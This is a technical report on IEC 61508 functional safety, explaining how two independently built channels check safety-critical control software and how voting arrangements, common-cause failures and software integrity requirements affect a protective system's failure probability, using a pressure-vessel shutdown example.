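# IEC 61508 and the use of two independently built channels to check safety-critical control software

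## Safety functions, kinds of failure and what it means for two channels to agree

IEC 61508 is the international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It covers protective systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shutdown systems on chemical plants, railway signalling and the interlocks on machine guards. Such a system reads sensors, compares the readings with limits, and operates a valve, brake or switch to prevent injury. Where a computer does the comparing, a mistake in its program can disable the protection, and nobody may notice until the plant needs it. An established way to look for such mistakes is to build the protection twice, with separate teams or tools, and treat any difference between the two as a fault. How well this works depends on which faults make the two differ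 and what happens to the plant when they do.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), replaced it, and IEC (2025) has put a draft of a third to the vote. According to the safety consultancy exida, much of the first edition came from a German standard, VDE 0801, and from the American committee ISA 84. The standard's seven parts cover general requirements, hardware and system design, software, definitions, example methods for setting integrity levels, guidelines for applying Parts 2 and 3, and a catalogue of techniques. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching compendium from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, anyone who claims compliance must meet Parts 1 to 4, and the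 other three are guidance. The first four parts are also a "basic safety publication", so IEC committees that write standards for one product or industry are to build on them where they apply. The resulting standards include IEC 61511 for the process industries, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants. Related standards include ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50128 for railway software. Manufacturers mostly work to IEC 61508, while plant owners work to the standard of their sector.

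### A pressure vessel

IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, gives an example that we use throughout. A valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to prevent the vessel from rupturing. We also assume that the same signal stops the pump that feeds the vessel, which shuts down the plant.

The vessel and its pump are the *equipment under control*, meaning the plant that poses the hazard. An ordinary control system holds the pressure at its working value. The protective system in this example is separate, although the standard also allows engineers to build safety functions into the ordinary controls.

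Opening the valve and stopping the pump at 2.6 bar is the *safety function*. A draft of Part 4 (IEC, 1997) defines the term as a function intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to one specific hazardous event. The definition is deliberately narrow. A valve that opens only after five seconds has failed, and a separate hazard such as overheating would need its own safety function. Each safety function also has a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of how dependable it must be, which the next section explains.

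The *safe state* here is an open valve and a stopped pump, but not all equipment has such a state. IEC notes in the same draft that some situations stay safe only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight is the obvious example. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, argues that an airbag does not perform a safety function as the standard defines it, because it protects people but the car is just as wrecked with it as without it. He suggests treating it as an honorary safety function. This is a fair criticism of the definition's wording, and the underlying point matters for two-channel designs because the rule "if the two disagree, go to the safe state" assumes that a safe state exists.

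A *demand* is an occasion on which the plant needs the safety function. Here, that happens each time the ordinary controls fail and the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. In the 1997 draft, a function counts as low demand if it has no more than one demand a year and no more than two for each periodic test. Anything more frequent counts as high demand or continuous. The vessel might have only one demand in several years, so a fault in its shutdown system can go unnoticed for years, because only a test, a demand or a continuous check, such as a second channel, will reveal it.

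### Wear and mistakes

A *random hardware failure* comes from physical deterioration, such as a valve corroding until it sticks or a pressure transmitter freezing at its last reading. Nobody can predict when a particular transmitter will fail, but a large population of them fails at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can estimate the probability of failure.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake. If a programmer types 26 bar instead of 2.6, every shutdown system with that program will ignore every demand. Replacing a failed unit with a new one of the same design does not help, because the new unit contains the same mistake. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents removes the cause. Many mistakes are harder to spot because they have no effect until a particular input or operating condition triggers them. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International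 Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, includes this feature in its account of systematic faults. IEC's 1997 draft adds that one can provoke a systematic failure at will by simulating its cause, which is why testing can find such failures. The 2010 edition states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified".

Sources differ on which failures are random. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, also includes slips in routine operation caused by tiredness or inattention. Mistakes in specification, design and code are systematic under either definition. A program does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

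Engineers were slow to give these mistakes their due. Until the 1980s shutdown logic mostly consisted of electromechanical relays, and designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failure. When industrial programmable controllers arrived, as Lundteigen recounts, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in protective systems at all, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time before some operating condition set it off. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and IEC reproduces the breakdown by primary cause:

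- specification: 44%
- changes after commissioning: 20%
- design and implementation: 15%
- operation and maintenance: 15%
- installation and commissioning: 6%

Nearly two thirds of the causes were therefore in place before the system entered service. The sample is small (the 6% is two incidents) and includes only systems that had already failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often control systems fail. It does suggest that a large share of failures start with a wrong or missing statement of what the system should do. Two teams working from the same specification will both build that error into their channels.

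### Why a copy is a poor check on a program

Suppose the vessel's shutdown program runs on two identical computers, each with its own pressure transmitter. If one transmitter freezes at 2.1 bar while the true pressure rises past 2.6 bar, only the computer with the working transmitter orders the shutdown. The difference between the two outputs reveals the failure. A burnt-out memory chip in one computer would show up in much the same way.

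If the program contains the mistyped limit of 26 bar, both computers will classify a pressure of 3 bar as safe, and will continue to do so as the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. Comparing their outputs does not reveal the error, and an operator may even be reassured that they match. Duplication exposes random hardware failures, but it hides systematic ones like this because both channels contain the same error.

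There are exceptions in both directions. Two copies rarely run in perfect step, so a programming fault that depends on exact timing may strike only one of them. Hardware failures, for their part, can arrive together. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) gives the case of three flow transmitters in one hot area, which overheating disables at the same time. This is a *common cause failure*: one event takes out several channels. IEC's 1997 draft expresses the underlying idea of dependence as an inequality. Two failures A and B are dependent if

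P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

The extreme case is two computers running copies of the same program. For a mistake in the shared code, P(A and B) equals P(A), so the second computer gives no protection against that mistake.

### Channels, diversity and the comparator

A *channel* is a set of elements that can carry out or check the safety function by itself. For the vessel, a full channel would run from a transmitter through a computer to a valve, but the word can also refer to part of that chain. A diagram in the 1997 draft shows a system with two channels of electronics that share one sensor and one output device. One could fairly call this a two-channel system, but if its only valve sticks, the pressure will keep rising even if both computers correctly order the shutdown.

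*Redundancy* means having more than the minimum needed to do the job, even if the extras are identical copies. *Diversity* means having different ways of doing it. For the vessel, the second channel might be a program written by another team in another language, or a mechanical pressure switch wired to a relay, with no software. Diversity comes in degrees. Two programs from separate teams offer some protection against a typing slip, because both teams are unlikely to make the same one. But if the specification wrongly sets the limit at 26 bar, both teams will implement 26 bar. Protecting against that error requires a difference earlier in development, such as a second, separate derivation of the limit.

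The *comparator* compares the channels' outputs and triggers the safe state when they disagree. With only two channels, it can detect a difference but cannot determine which channel is wrong. Everything passes through this single element, so engineers try to keep it very simple.

### Two meanings of "agree"

In the notation MooN, also written XooY, the first number is how many of the total channels must call for the safe state before the system enters it. In a 1oo2 ("one out of two") arrangement, either channel alone can shut the plant down. A 2oo2 arrangement needs both, and a 2oo3 arrangement needs any two of the three.

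The requirement that two channels "must agree" can mean either of two opposite designs. If both must agree before the plant may run, either channel can stop it, and the shutdown rule is 1oo2. If both must agree before the plant shuts down, either channel can keep it running, and the shutdown rule is 2oo2.

| Channel A | Channel B | Both must agree before the plant may run (1oo2 for shutdown) | Both must agree before it shuts down (2oo2 for shutdown) |
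|---|---|---|---|
| run | run | runs | runs |
| shut down | run | shuts down | runs |
| run | shut down | shuts down | runs |
| shut down | shut down | shuts down | shuts down |

The difference can be just in how two contacts are wired. Suppose an electric current holds the vessel's relief valve closed, the valve springs open when the current stops, and each channel can interrupt the current by opening one contact. If the contacts are in series, either channel can open the valve, but if they are in parallel, both must act.

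Each arrangement's strength comes with a different weakness. A system can miss a real hazard, or it can order a *spurious trip*, a shutdown when there is no hazard. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, following Part 4, classes a failure that sets off the safety function needlessly as a "safe failure". That is right for the vessel, but someone still has to restart the plant. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose each channel misses 1 demand in 100 and gives a false order to shut down once in ten years, and the two fail independently.

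Under 1oo2, the system misses a hazard only if both channels miss it, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. But a false order from either channel stops the plant, so spurious trips double to one every five years. Under 2oo2, the system misses a hazard if either channel does. The probability is 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50, which is twice that of a single channel, but spurious trips become very rare because they need two false orders at once. Adding a third channel and using 2oo3 gives most of both benefits. The system misses about 3 demands in 10,000, and one faulty channel can neither stop the plant nor block a shutdown, but there is an extra channel to build and maintain.

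All of this arithmetic assumes that the two channels fail independently. If both run the same program, and the 1 in 100 chance of failure comes entirely from a mistake in that program, 1oo2 misses 1 demand in 100, just as a single channel does.

A 2oo2 system with a comparator that orders a shutdown whenever the channels differ behaves as 1oo2, because the channels differ as soon as only one of them calls for shutdown. Designers who want to keep the plant running must instead have the comparator raise an alarm and leave the decision to a person or another system. Diverse channels also differ for harmless reasons. One computer may read 2.59 bar at the moment the other reads 2.60, and a comparator with no tolerance for that difference will trip the plant unnecessarily.

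### Differential dual-channel validation

In this report, *differential dual-channel validation* means building two independent implementations of one safety function, comparing them, and counting any disagreement as a detected fault. The comparison can take place in testing, where people have time to investigate each difference before release, or in operation, where the response has to be automatic and, for the vessel, fit within the two seconds.

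IEC 61508 does not use the phrase "independently built channels", but it has three related terms. *Diverse redundancy* means different implementations of the same function working side by side. A *diverse monitor* is a separate and different element that monitors the main one and can force the safe state. *Back-to-back testing* means running two versions on the same inputs before release and examining every difference.

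In IEC 61508, "validation" is a specific step in the safety lifecycle, the sequence of 16 phases from the first concept of a plant to its decommissioning. Phase 13, overall safety validation, comes after installation. In Lundteigen's account, engineers then confirm at the site that the safety systems can together manage the hazards. Ladkin would have called this step verification, and he remarks that different engineering trades use the two words in opposite senses. The step checks the installed system against its safety requirements. Agreement between two channels does not replace that check, because both may depart from the requirements in the same way, or the requirements may be wrong.

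Either channel can be a *learned controller*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or developed by trial and error instead of writing it line by line. If the network stays fixed after training, it makes the same errors whenever it gets the same inputs. A copy on a second computer makes those errors too, so comparing the two does not reveal them, just as it would not reveal a mistyped limit present in both.

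## How a safety integrity level is set and calculated

### From a hazard to a target

Engineers decide how dependable the vessel's shutdown must be before they choose its equipment. They often begin with a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a workshop in which people who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section, combining each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure" in the vessel, they identify a cause, such as a control valve that sticks shut, and the consequence, a rupture, then estimate how often this would happen without a shutdown system.

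Suppose they estimate that the ordinary controls let the pressure reach 2.6 bar once in five years, and that the company tolerates one rupture in 10,000 years. Lundteigen uses these two frequencies for a tank. When demands are rare,

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD,

where PFD is the average probability that the safety function fails on demand. With 0.2 demands a year and a tolerable 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, the PFD must not exceed 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 2,000 demands. IEC 61508 links each SIL to a tenfold range of PFD, and this target is in the range for SIL 3.

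| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

PFH is the average rate of dangerous failures per hour, and it suits functions that have to work often. If a guard on a press has to act every minute, the next demand will expose a failure long before any periodic test does, so accidents happen at roughly the rate at which the guard fails.

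Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, writes that the reasons for these limits are not public. She suggests that a function that fails more than once in ten demands hardly counts as protection, and that nobody could gather enough evidence to support a claim below 10⁻⁵. Steps of ten also suit figures that are uncertain by about a factor of ten. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling relies on it.

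The company need not get the whole reduction from one function. Together, a shutdown system with a PFD of 10⁻² and a separate mechanical relief valve that fails on 5% of demands would also reach 5 × 10⁻⁴, provided they fail independently. Many plants do this multiplication in a layers of protection analysis, a table with a row for each cause of the accident and a column for each protection. By convention, analysts credit the ordinary controls with stopping at most nine in ten of the events they could prevent, because a higher figure would amount to claiming a SIL for them.

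The target is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the pressure reached 2.6 bar once a year instead of once every five years, the required PFD would be 10⁻⁴, on the border of SIL 4. A company or a regulator has to decide the tolerable accident rate, because it cannot be calculated.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so a transmitter with a SIL 2 certificate does not by itself make the function SIL 2. The level also determines how strict the requirements for design methods and procedures are. These requirements matter most for software, which has no failure rate to put into the formulas below.

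### Failures that stay hidden

A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from working, whereas a safe failure only causes a spurious trip. The same fault can be either, depending on the safety action. A valve that won't close is a dangerous failure if the safety action is to close it, but a safe one if the action is to open it. The vessel's relief valve has to open, so sticking shut is its dangerous failure.

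Automatic diagnostics detect some dangerous failures within seconds. Many pressure transmitters send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a simple range check detects a broken wire, which carries no current. The same check misses a transmitter stuck at 2.1 bar, because that reading is plausible. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect.

Comparing two channels is a form of diagnostic. It exposes a frozen transmitter but not a relief valve that has seized shut, because a seized valve looks the same as a working one when both are closed. Such failures remain hidden until a *proof test*, a periodic check in which technicians operate the equipment and repair whatever has failed.

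### One channel and two

Let λ be a channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures, and T the time between proof tests. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It starts at zero after each test and climbs to λT just before the next one, so its average is

PFD (one channel, 1oo1) = λT/2.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one such failure in 114 years, and the test interval T is one year (8,760 hours), then λT = 0.00876 and the PFD is about 4.4 × 10⁻³. This is in the SIL 2 range and nearly nine times the vessel's target. With this shutdown system, the vessel would rupture about once in 1,140 years.

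The formula leaves out the failures that diagnostics detect, because technicians usually repair them quickly. When Lundteigen includes detected failures at three times the undetected rate, with eight hours to repair each one, the PFD rises only from 4.38 × 10⁻³ to 4.41 × 10⁻³. But retrieving equipment from the seabed can take months. With a repair time of 2,000 hours, the same detected failures would add 6 × 10⁻³, more than the undetected ones, unless the plant stopped during repairs.

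For two identical channels that must both call for shutdown (2oo2), the PFD is λT, about 8.8 × 10⁻³. If either can order it (1oo2) and they fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is

PFD (1oo2, independent failures) = (λT)²/3.

For the vessel this is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 170 times better than one channel and well into the SIL 4 range.

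Multiplying the two channels' average PFDs gives (λT/2)², or (λT)²/4, which is a quarter lower than the correct value of (λT)²/3. Both channels are least likely to have failed just after the yearly test and most likely to have failed just before the next, so the average probability that both have failed is higher than the product of their averages. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that most software for fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) wrongly multiplies the averages.

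The method in IEC 61508 gives the same result in a different way. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, give the average duration of each state as T/2 after the first failure and T/3 after the second. The first failure, in either channel, occurs at a rate of 2λ. The other channel then fails at a rate of λ during the remaining T/2, and both stay failed for T/3. The product, 2λ × λT/2 × T/3, is (λT)²/3.

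### The common-cause term

The 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ figure is correct only if nothing ever disables both channels at once. To allow for common cause failures, engineers split each channel's failure rate in two. A share β, the *beta factor*, consists of failures that strike both channels together, and the remaining 1 − β strike one channel alone. The common share behaves like a single channel, whatever the redundancy, so

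PFD (1oo2) = (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β = 10%, the first term is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ just meets the target of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Other values of β give the following results for the same two channels.

| β | PFD | SIL range | Part due to common cause | One rupture in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | none | 195,000 years |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 64% | 73,000 years |
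| 2% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 78% | 45,000 years |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 90% | 21,000 years |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 95% | 11,000 years |
| 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 | all | 1,140 years |

Even when β is 1%, most of the remaining risk comes from the two channels failing together. If β is above about 11%, the design misses its target. Adding channels barely helps, even when any one channel can act alone. For β = 5%, Lundteigen calculates a PFD of 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ with two such channels and 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ with either three or four. Without common cause failures, the third channel would have cut the PFD by a factor of about 150.

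That result partly reflects a crude model, in which a common cause always disables every channel. The PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, multiplies β by a factor that depends on the voting. The factor is 1 for 1oo2, 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2 for 2oo3, because a 2oo3 system fails when any two of its three channels fail. The choice of model can affect whether a design passes. For the vessel's channels in a 2oo3 arrangement with β = 5%, the crude model gives a PFD of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the target, and the PDS method gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, which narrowly misses it.

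### Where beta comes from

Common cause failures are rare, so few plants have enough of them to estimate β from their own records. Engineers instead take β from a handbook, a product's certificate or a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains a general checklist, and IEC 62061 has one for machinery. In the IEC 62061 checklist, the assessor answers a series of questions and adds up the points for each "yes". Separate routes for the two channels' signal cables earn 5 points. Sensing by different physical principles earns 10, and combining electronics with another technology, such as a relay, earns 8. Analysing field failures and feeding the results back into the design earns 9, and having designers who understand common cause failure earns 4. A total of up to 35 points gives a β of 10%, 36 to 65 gives 5%, 66 to 85 gives 2%, and a higher total gives 1%.

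Lundteigen's worked example scores 77, so β is 2%. If a second assessor decided that the sensing principles are not really different and that the designers' training was inadequate, the score would fall to 63 and β would rise to 5%. The vessel's PFD would then more than double, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, although the equipment is the same.

Handbook values have a similar basis. A 2009 draft of the PDS data handbook gave β as 6% for process transmitters, 5% for most valves, 7% for standard industrial controllers and 3% for hard-wired logic. SINTEF described the figures for transmitters and valves as estimates updated from older values and reviews of operating plants. The right value also depends on how a plant installs and maintains its equipment, and SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers methods for estimating β for each plant. The numbers are not arbitrary,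 since the checklist gives credit for measures that plainly matter, such as separation and diversity. But the checklist can't justify the second digit of a PFD, because the PFD of a redundant system is nearly proportional to β.

The causes themselves are often mistakes. Lundteigen lists four ways in which a redundant pair could fail together:

- Technicians calibrate both pressure transmitters with the same wrong procedure.
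- The pipes that connect both transmitters to the process plug up, because an incomplete specification left out an alarm for failed heating.
- Water gets into both valve actuators and freezes, because a faulty specification led to a poor design.
- Both valves corrode under the same inadequate maintenance.

Wear or weather contributes to some of these, but each starts with a human error that both channels share. Beta therefore brings some systematic failures into a calculation meant for random ones, but only where someone can estimate λ, which rules out software mistakes.

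### What else the formulas leave out

Engineers who use these formulas assume that the failure rate λ is constant, so they leave out early defects and wear towards the end of a device's life. They also treat the channels as identical and assume that tests and repairs are instant and perfect.

Perfect testing is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Technicians can close one shutdown valve at a time, but they can rarely rehearse a shutdown of the whole plant, in which many valves draw on the same hydraulic supply. Lundteigen mentions tests that find 85% to 95% of hidden failures, while the rest are found at an overhaul. If the yearly test on the vessel finds 90% and an overhaul every ten years finds the remainder, the PFD of one channel rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 8.3 × 10⁻³. With β at 10%, the common-cause term for two channels is then 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is enough on its own for the design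 to fail.

The vessel example also treats each channel as one unit with one λ. In practice, engineers calculate the PFD of the sensors, the logic and the valves separately and add them. Lundteigen's example has three sensors in a 2oo3 vote, one logic unit and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Without common cause failures, the total is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which she puts in SIL 2 but which is SIL 3 by her own table. With β at 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves, the total rises to 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. The common-cause term for the valves makes up more than half of this higher total.

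### Limits that apply whatever the PFD

An optimistic λ gives an optimistic PFD, so IEC 61508 also limits the SIL that a designer may claim, based on two properties that depend less on the exact failure rates. Lundteigen compares these limits to "brake pads" on trust in the calculation.

*Hardware fault tolerance* is the number of dangerous faults that a set of equipment can have and still perform its safety function. It is 0 for a single channel, 1 for 1oo2 or 2oo3, and 2 for 1oo3. A 2oo2 pair also has a tolerance of 0, so the second channel does not increase it.

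The *safe failure fraction* is the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

safe failure fraction = (λ_safe + λ_detected) / (λ_safe + λ_detected + λ_undetected),

where the last two rates refer to dangerous failures. IEC also distinguishes type A devices, whose ways of failing engineers know well, from type B devices, which include most programmable ones. The table gives the highest SIL that each combination may claim.

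| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | not allowed / SIL 1 / SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| above 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

Suppose the vessel's two channels are programmable and have a safe failure fraction of 85%. Their PFD of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ is good enough for SIL 3, but the designer may claim only SIL 2. To claim SIL 3, the designer could add a third channel that can also act alone, use simpler devices, or improve the diagnostics until the fraction reaches 90%.

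A device can raise its safe failure fraction by tripping more often for no reason. A device with one undetected dangerous failure, two detected dangerous failures and two safe failures per million hours has a fraction of 4/5, or 80%. If the safe failures rise from two to seven, the fraction becomes 9/10 and the device moves up a row, although it misses as many demands as before. In the 2010 edition, IEC closed a related loophole by creating separate categories for failures that have no effect on the safety function, so manufacturers cannot count them as safe.

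Diverse channels often have different ratings, and IEC 61508 has a rule for combining them. Each channel has the level of its weakest device, and the combination has the level of its best channel plus its hardware fault tolerance. If a SIL 2 channel and a SIL 1 channel can each perform the safety function alone, the hardware fault tolerance is one. The pair may therefore claim SIL 3 as far as hardware architecture goes.

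IEC offers another route that does not use the safe failure fraction. It requires no fault tolerance for SIL 1 or for SIL 2 with rare demands, a fault tolerance of 1 for SIL 3, and 2 for SIL 4. The failure rates must come from operating experience in similar conditions, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. IEC does not specify how much experience is enough. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 installed units 3.4 years to collect. A software or hardware upgrade during that time can invalidate the data.

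### A published calculation

For machinery, engineers generally work with PFH. The formulas follow from the same reasoning. One channel has a PFH of λ. Two independent channels both fail within a test interval with probability (λT)², and dividing by the T hours in the interval gives λ²T, so

PFH (1oo2) = (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ.

Each of the vessel's channels would have a PFH of 10⁻⁶ on its own, which is in the SIL 1 range. With β = 10%, the pair would have a PFH of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 range, and common cause failures would account for 93% of it.

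Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, quote a complete calculation from Siemens, the manufacturer they work for. It covers an emergency stop in which a button signals a fail-safe controller, which cuts the power through two contactors (heavy relays). The figures are a reference example and do not describe the robot, which would fall over if a contactor cut its power. The two columns come from two machinery standards that engineers may use for the same equipment.

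| Part of the emergency stop | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total failure rate is the sum of the parts' rates because a failure of any one part prevents the stop. Under IEC 62061 the total is about one dangerous failure in 9,200 years of continuous service, which is in the SIL 3 range. The controller's rate is the sum of the published rates for the processor, the input module and the output module. Contactors wear out with use, so their rate is based on how many operations they survive and what fraction of their failures are dangerous. The β for the redundant parts is 10%, which Ding and colleagues call conservative, and the diagnostic coverage is at least 99%.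 For the button, that coverage comes from the input module comparing redundant signals, the simplest form of two-channel comparison.

The two standards' results differ by a factor of five for the contactors and, in the opposite direction, by a factor of nearly eight for the button. The totals are closer, but they fall on either side of 10⁻⁸, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Neither column is obviously wrong, so a PFH of this kind is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

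The failure rates used in the calculation also come from the manufacturers. Lundteigen notes that these rates omit systematic faults and site conditions, and that failures found during operation often have systematic causes. IEC 61511 therefore requires plant owners to record failures and repeat the calculation at regular intervals. If λ for the vessel's channels is twice the original estimate, the pair's PFD rises to 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ and misses the target. Testing every six months instead of every year brings it back to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, because the formula depends only on β and the product λT.

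## What IEC 61508 asks of software and how it credits a second channel

More frequent testing brings the vessel's hardware back under its target, but it does little to catch a programming error that appears only in conditions the technicians never reproduce. IEC 61508 therefore sets rules for developing software and grades each program by how strict the rules its developers followed were.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

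IEC allots no share of a SIL's failure range to software. In its draft of the new Part 2, IEC explains that the requirements on systematic faults are based on industry experience and judgement. A designer who meets all the requirements may consider the target failure rate achieved, although nobody has measured how much the software contributes to it.

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, writes that many national committee members explain this by the limits of testing. Suppose a program in continuous use fails at a constant rate λ under realistic conditions. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers must test until this probability drops to 5%, which takes ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ, hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6/λ hours.

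| SIL | Highest PFH allowed | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Testing on 100 computers at once would shorten the 34 years for SIL 1 to about four months, but SIL 3 would still take 34 years. Any change to the program means the testing has to start again.

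Testing is more practical for a function that acts only on demand. For the vessel's target PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the same reasoning gives 6,000 simulated demands without a failure. The hardware in the earlier design uses 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ of that target, so a program shared by both channels would have to pass roughly 75,000 demands to fit within the remainder. At one minute each, that is under two months of testing. But the simulated demands must resemble those the plant will produce, and the engineers will not simulate a cause of rising pressure that they never thought of.

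IEC does leave some room for statistics when the software already exists. Part 7 has an annex, which IEC (2010) classes as informative, on a probabilistic approach to pre-developed software, and a developer may also argue that a program is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a British guide for assessors, sets out what that argument needs:

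- an auditable count of the copies in service, which excludes blocks of licences that nobody may be using
- a record of reported faults, with an allowance for the ones that users never report
- similar operating conditions in the new application
- a comparison with the failure figures for the SIL, with a confidence estimate

### Systematic capability and the software lifecycle

*Systematic capability* (SC) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well the developers of an element have protected it against systematic failure. IEC introduced the term in the 2010 edition. The first edition had nearly the same tables of techniques, but users interpreted them in different ways. Unlike a SIL, SC belongs to a single element, such as a program or a transmitter. Designers can use an SC 3 program in a SIL 3 function if they follow the conditions in its safety manual.

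Part 3 divides software development into phases with defined inputs and outputs. For the vessel, the team would first write a software safety requirements specification, which includes the 2.6 bar limit and the two-second response, and plan how to validate the program. It would then design the architecture, choose a language and compiler, write the detailed design and the code, and test the modules separately and together. Finally, it would load the program onto its hardware and validate it against the specification. Before any later change, the team has to work out which phases the change affects and repeat them.

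The requirements for each phase become stricter as the SIL rises. According to the 61508 Association, carefully structured ordinary language may be enough for a specification at SIL 1 or 2. At SIL 3, developers should use semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams with precisely defined symbols, and trace every software requirement to a system requirement and back. At SIL 4, IEC highly recommends formal methods, in which the specification is written mathematically.

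An informative annex to Part 3 also grades evidence from R1 to R3 for rigour. Testing that relies on the tester's judgement is R1. Testing against objective criteria, such as the share of the program's branches covered, is R2. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The minimum is R1 for SIL 1 and 2, and R2 for SIL 3 wherever a suitable method exists. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available.

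People outside the development team then assess the work, and how independent they must be also depends on the level. At SIL 1 the assessor must be at least an independent person, at SIL 2 an independent person or department, at SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and at SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the stricter one is more appropriate when there is a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity or newer technology. A separate part of the same company can count as an independent organisation if it has its own management and resources. Independent assessment doesn't guarantee that two channels are independent of each other, because even an assessor from an independent organisation can approve two programs with the same mistake.

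### Techniques that involve a second program

Tables in the annexes of Part 3 list techniques for each phase and grade them at each SIL. A technique can be highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), neither recommended nor discouraged (a dash), or not recommended (NR). Developers who leave out an HR technique or use an NR one have to justify the choice. Developers may also use an unlisted technique if they can convince the assessor that it serves the same purpose.

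Four entries in the architecture table describe a second program that works alongside the first. The fifth technique in the table below, back-to-back testing, takes place before release. The right-hand columns show how each technique would handle two mistakes in the vessel's shutdown program.

| Technique | Second program for the vessel | Finds 26 bar typed into the main program? | Finds 26 bar in the specification? |
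|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse monitor on the same computer | A small separate task that opens the valve if the pressure passes a fixed bound | Yes | Only if the bound comes from another source |
| Diverse monitor on a separate computer | The same check on its own processor | Yes | Only if the bound comes from another source |
| Diverse redundancy from the same specification | A full shutdown program by a second team | Yes | No |
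| Functionally diverse redundancy from different specifications | A full program with its own requirements, for example one that trips on temperature | Yes | Yes, unless its own specification has a related error |
| Back-to-back testing | Another version that receives the same test pressures before release | Yes, if the tests include pressures between 2.6 and 26 bar | No, if both versions follow that specification |

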